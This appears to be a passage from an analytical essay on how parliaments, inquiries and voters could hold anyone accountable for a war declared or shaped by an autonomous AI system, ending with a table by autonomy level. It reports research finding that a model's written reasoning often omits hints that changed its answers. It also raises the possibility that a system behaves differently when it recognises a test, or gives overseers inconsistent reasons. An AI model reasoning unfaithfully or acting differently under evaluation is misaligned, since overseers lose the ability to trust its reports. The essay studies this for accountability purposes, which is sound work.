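The sanctions were light and mostly came before the Chilcot report. Blair's party stayed in power in 2005 with its majority cut by about 100 seats, and he had been out of office for nine years when the report came out in 2016. The families of dead soldiers mainly got an authoritative account of who had decided what, and why.

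### The same inquiry after a machine's war

Suppose Britain runs a Level 5 system that attacks a state because it wrongly concludes the state is hiding chemical weapons. A later inquiry asks Chilcot's questions again.

An inquiry might get better answers to some questions. If the ministry kept proper logs, they would show every report the system had read and every message it had sent, so a private promise to an ally would be easy to find. People still argue about whether Blair had decided on war by the summer of 2002 or only in March 2003. Logs might settle that kind of argument, unless the system had moved towards war through hundreds of small steps.

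An inquiry would have less legal advice to examine. An attorney general might have approved the system's general rules years earlier, but nobody would have advised on this particular war. The Iraq Inquiry could ask Goldsmith why he had changed his mind. If the system first found the attack unlawful and then lawful, an inquiry would have two outputs and no lawyer to question about the difference.

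The hardest question would be why the state went to war instead of waiting for more inspections. Blair answered that he had judged it too dangerous to leave Saddam in power. Many people thought this was a bad answer, but they could hold him to it because the judgement was his. If the machine had declared the war, the prime minister could truthfully say that she had made no judgement about it.

But the inquiry would also have new questions that many people could answer. Who wrote the system's goal, and did they realise that "protect Britain from chemical weapons" might lead to an invasion? Who gave the system access to the armed forces? Which test results did ministers see? If the system had nearly attacked someone the year before, why did they leave it on? Named people would have taken these decisions, and some of them would probably have left minutes.

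Britain has already held a long inquiry of this type. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them on figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. The inquiry questioned the people who had bought, built and defended the software. It showed that an inquiry can judge people for trusting a machine, although it came far too late for many of the victims. English courts had made the problem worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. An inquiry into an automated war would need to start without that presumption.

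Voters, parliaments and inquiries could still judge the decision to install, configure and keep the system. An inquiry could also judge the war itself from the facts, as Chilcot did when he found that the invasion of Iraq was not a last resort. But it might not find anyone who had believed the war was worth fighting and could be asked to defend that belief to the bereaved families.

### Logs and written explanations

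The reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its choice. This weakens one possible argument for automation, that the system would explain its decisions in more detail than any minister.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers slipped hints about the answers into questions to test whether a model's written reasoning would disclose what had influenced its answer. When a hint had changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. That model is long obsolete, and newer ones may disclose more or less, but an inquiry could not assume that their written reasoning included everything that had influenced a decision.

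The inquiry could, however, rerun the decision, which was impossible with Blair. Suppose the system's explanation cites one intelligence report as the reason for attacking. The inquiry runs the same system 1,000 times on the same inputs, and the system chooses war 900 times. In another 1,000 runs without the report, it chooses war 880 times. The report evidently made little difference, despite the explanation. By removing other items in turn, investigators might find out what did matter.

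This would be a real gain for accountability, possibly the biggest that automated decisions offer. It depends on the ministry having kept the exact version of the model, its instructions and everything it had read, and on the supplier allowing the tests. The system might also behave differently if it recognised the rerun as a test. The tests would show what caused the decision, such as a high sensitivity to reports about ports, but not whether a port was a good enough reason to go to war.

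A minister's account also commits her in a way that a model's does not. If she tells Parliament that she acted on a certain report, she can't easily give another reason a week later, and by convention ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament should resign. A model might give two committees different reasons for the same war, and it has no career to lose. The minister might even be less likely to have to resign, because she could read out the model's explanation in good faith and, if it turned out to be false, say that she had only passed it on.

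### When the records are missing or unreadable

Sarah Logan, a researcher at the Australian National University, thinks accountability doesn't require a full understanding of how the software works. Democracies usually rely on records of meetings to work out who was responsible for a bad war, and AI may leave no comparable records that people can read. According to Erskine and Miller's summary, she proposes borrowing from the rules of evidence in international criminal law, where judges regularly establish responsibility without complete records.

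The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which sat from 1993 to 2017, is the best example of a court that often lacked the kind of state files the Nuremberg judges had from the Nazi government. It had to weigh DNA matches and satellite images, which its judges were not trained to assess.

The judges managed this in three ways. First, they looked for corroboration. In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, evidence from mass graves supported survivors' accounts of executions. Second, they let the parties contest the science. In the *Popović* case, defence experts attacked the methods used to identify the dead, and the judges decided that the attack had only strengthened the DNA evidence. Third, they considered whether an item was authentic, partly by asking whether its source was trustworthy.

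An inquiry into a war declared by an AI system could do the same without anyone having to understand every calculation in the model. It could compare the system's stated reasons with cables and photographs from other sources, let rival experts challenge those reasons using competing systems, and check who had handled the logs and training data.

Logan's proposal works well for facts, such as whether the rival was moving missiles, but less well for the choice of war, which nobody can check against known answers as they can a DNA match. The tribunal also had defendants, such as Krstić, whom its evidence connected to crimes. After a fully automated decision, the evidence might lead only to a model, or it might lead back to the people who switched it on.

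The United States supplied the satellite images on condition that nobody discussed in court how it had made them, and the judges admitted them anyway. An AI company might ask for similar terms to protect its trade secrets. An inquiry that agreed would have to trust the company's account of how its system worked, which is what the inquiry was supposed to investigate.

### Parliaments that find out afterwards

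A parliament may want a say before a war starts, as well as an inquiry afterwards. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, describes how legislatures were already losing that say. Governments have moved from large wars towards smaller operations, including cyber operations, that the public seldom notices and that need little support from legislators. Many constitutions also let the executive respond to a sudden attack without a vote, so legislators often learn the facts afterwards.

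Automation shortens the time available even further. Deeks cites a report that the US National Security Agency developed, or tried to develop, software that would detect a cyber attack, stop it and launch a counterattack on its own. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Two automated systems could finish a damaging exchange in seconds. Even if the resolution covered such an exchange, which is doubtful when no troops are involved, Congress would learn of it too late to prevent it.

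She also expects influence to shift within governments, from foreign, intelligence and justice ministries towards defence ministries. This matters for accountability because arguments between departments expose bad plans and leave written records. The Iraq Inquiry would have had far fewer documents to examine if one office had handled everything. A Level 5 system could remove those arguments altogether.

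Deeks wants legislatures to gain more technical expertise and pass laws limiting how the executive develops and uses autonomous cyber tools. She also wants civilian officials and lawyers from several executive agencies to help write the rules. This is good advice for a narrow system. Parliament could debate a rule such as "never retaliate against a third country", and later check whether the system had followed it. Parliament would have much less to debate if the system were told to pursue the national interest. Members would be choosing a decision-maker, as voters do when they elect a president, and they would need the power to dismiss it.

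Secrecy makes all of this oversight harder. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks describes how the opacity of AI adds to the secrecy that already surrounds national security. Legislators with security clearance may gain access to classified briefings and find that the officials don't know why the software acted either.

Osoba proposes a minimal governance standard for military institutions that use AI, adapted from the private sector. He hopes it would encourage a culture of accountability that combines technical knowledge with good judgement. Commercial standards typically require organisations to assign roles, assess risks and audit themselves. If a foreign ministry had done this, an inquiry would know which witnesses to call and what warnings those witnesses had received.

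Standards are hard to enforce on a defence ministry. A company may follow one because its customers, insurers or regulators insist, but a ministry has no customers and usually classifies its own audits. A standard would be more effective if a parliamentary committee could see the audit results and the system's funding depended on them. In the policy report that Erskine edited, Deeks also recommends openness about what reviewers find after an AI error, modelled on existing reviews of civilian casualties. Those reviews depend on somebody noticing the error, and nobody may ever notice that a first strike was needless.

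### Companies outside the forum

The people who understand the system best may not work for the state. Hammond-Errey (2026) argues in *Architectures of AI* that a few technology companies control so much of the data, computing power and expertise behind AI that they can coerce, influence or tempt smaller states in decisions about force. She cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure market. A local subsidiary of Amazon will run the AU$2 billion cloud that Australia is funding for its top-secret intelligence.

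Ukraine's armed forces, for example, relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellites to communicate during the war, and at least 18 American technology companies offered the country help, often for free. Ukrainian voters had no say over these companies. A company that supplied a Level 5 system would have even more influence, because an ordinary update to the model could change the state's foreign policy without any minister intending it.

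Parliaments have trouble questioning such companies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, declined to appear before a House of Commons committee investigating disinformation, and the committee could do little to compel a foreigner living abroad. The inquiry into the chemical-weapons war might face the same refusal if it asked why the supplier had changed the model in March.

Hammond-Errey gives stronger evidence that states depend on companies than that companies lead states into war. Her examples mostly show companies giving or withdrawing services once a war had started, and none shows a company pushing a state into one. She also argues, plausibly, that platforms shape what voters think about war. But her main illustration is that 97% of Russians did not believe separatists had shot down flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, which is better evidence of the influence of a state that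 controls its media.

Governments can also pressure companies. Hammond-Errey recounts that Microsoft blocked the official email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in May 2025, after the United States sanctioned him. For a country that rents its diplomatic system from an American company, the US government may be a greater danger than the company itself. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, treats the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of the company's models as a contest over who controls security capabilities that private firms build and run. If even the Pentagon has to fight for that control, a smaller state would be in a weak position.

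A state can reduce the problem through its contracts. Deeks recommends terms that let the buyer see a system's data, training process and known limitations. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) goes further and proposes making the model replaceable and keeping authority with humans and the state. A government could then punish a bad supplier by replacing its model. This would help an inquiry less, because an inquiry needs the old model preserved unchanged.

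### Learning from censure

Accountability is also meant to improve later decisions. After the Chilcot inquiry reported, the British government reviewed how officials advise ministers, challenge plans and keep records. Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis treat this as institutional learning, in which a state examines its own conduct and changes how it works.

They argue that AI could weaken this ability, even if it only advises. According to Erskine and Miller, they expect a state that relies on such systems to respond less to criticism from other states and so be less likely to respect the limits on using force. They see several causes. New systems disrupt existing chains of command, nobody can fully review an opaque recommendation, and officials may drop checks that have come to seem redundant. Models trained on the past may also make a new approach harder to imagine.

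The last of these seems the weakest, since anyone can tell a current model to consider untried options. There is also a case for the opposite conclusion, because engineers could retrain a diplomatic system in weeks, while changing the habits of a foreign ministry may take a generation. If the world condemned Britain for ignoring the inspectors, engineers could make the next version wait for them.

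But retraining only helps if someone knows what went wrong and wants to fix it. A government that mainly wanted the criticism to stop could train the system to give more persuasive reasons for the same policy. Erskine and Davis's argument is conceptual, and they offer no data on whether states that use AI learn more slowly. Still, their concern fits a Level 5 system better than the advisory tools they wrote about, because a ministry that never makes decisions has little experience to learn from.

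### Why voters make threats believable

Voters' power to punish leaders may also affect whether other states believe what their country says. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon argued that a domestic audience will punish a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down. He called this punishment an audience cost. The prospect of it gives the leader a reason to carry out the threat, which gives a rival a reason to believe it.

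Let *w* be what fighting is worth to the leader, compared with dropping the matter without making a threat, and let *a* be the audience cost of backing down after a threat. Once she has made the threat, she will fight if *w* is greater than −*a*. If *w* is −10, she would rather drop the matter than fight. But if *a* is 15, she will fight after making the threat, because backing down would be worse, at −15.

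A leader for whom war is worth −50 would still back down and accept the loss of 15. Knowing this, she will hesitate to bluff, so the rival can learn something just from a leader making a public threat. If *a* were zero, she could bluff without penalty at home, and the rival would learn much less from a threat.

Voters can punish the minister who keeps an AI system running but not the system itself, and her possible defeat would affect its choices only if its designers had programmed it to take that into account. That would be a strange design, because the system could then favour starting a war to save a politician's career. Designers could instead make it carry out its threats automatically, but such commitments are dangerous. Otherwise, a rival would have to judge its threats by its record, which a software update might make useless.

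There is good experimental evidence that audience costs exist. Michael Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked American adults about a president's response to one country invading another. Disapproval was 33% when the president stayed out from the start and 49% when he threatened to intervene and then didn't.

It is less clear that audience costs matter much in real crises. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) showed that when a leader backs down from a threat, part of the public's disapproval is for making the threat rather than for backing down. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that a president who backs down loses less support if he says new information changed his mind. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) pointed out that leaders usually keep their threats vague, and that the public cares more about the policy than about the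 leader's consistency. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them.

Removing the leader would probably make a state's threats slightly less credible. The effect might be larger when the state threatened to fight over something minor, since rivals already doubt such threats. Removing the leader could also help, because audience costs trap leaders in wars they no longer want, and a system without voters could back down without being punished for it. This would only work if the system would make concessions, and the models in Payne's tournament never made any.

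The same voters would have to decide whom to punish for a war the AI system had started. G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten (1993) found that voters punish governments for a bad economy more reliably when it is clear who is responsible. If wars work similarly, a government could lose fewer votes for an automated war than for one it had chosen. Voters would be even worse off if both main parties had supported the system, because they could vote the government out and still have the system deciding on war.

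### From Level 1 to Level 5

Accountability would start to weaken well before a machine could declare war. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, are less worried about a system telling a leader to fight than about subtle influence that is hard to trace. In their hypothetical example, some models monitor sensors for signs of escalation while others flag unusual items in intelligence and news reports. Their combined threat analysis goes to the leader and to models that suggest strategies. A minister who read only the analysis could explain her decision honestly to Parliament and still leave out whatever had influenced it most.

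The table applies the four parts to each of Selva-Radov's levels, for a democracy that keeps good records.

| Level | Known decision-maker | Explanation | Forum | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assists diplomats | The minister | Hers, though software may have shaped it unnoticed | Parliament, inquiries and voters, as now | As now |
| 2: handles some tasks | The minister, except for details of the talks | Hers for the aims, and logs for how the talks went | As now, if members can see the logs | As now |
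| 3: picks from a list that people wrote | Whoever wrote the list and oversees its use | Officials can defend every item on the list, but perhaps not each choice | Parliament can debate the list in advance | Dismissal for a bad list or poor oversight |
| 4: any policy short of war | Whoever set the goal and keeps the system on, but nobody for a particular move | Humans for the goal, and logs and reruns for the move | Mostly after the event | Loss of office, if those responsible are still there, or withdrawal of the system |
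| 5: all diplomacy, including declaring war | Whoever installed, configured and kept the system, but nobody for the war | Humans for trusting the system, but nobody who judged this war worth fighting | Parliament can vote on the system in advance, but on the war only afterwards | As at Level 4, but too late to prevent the war |
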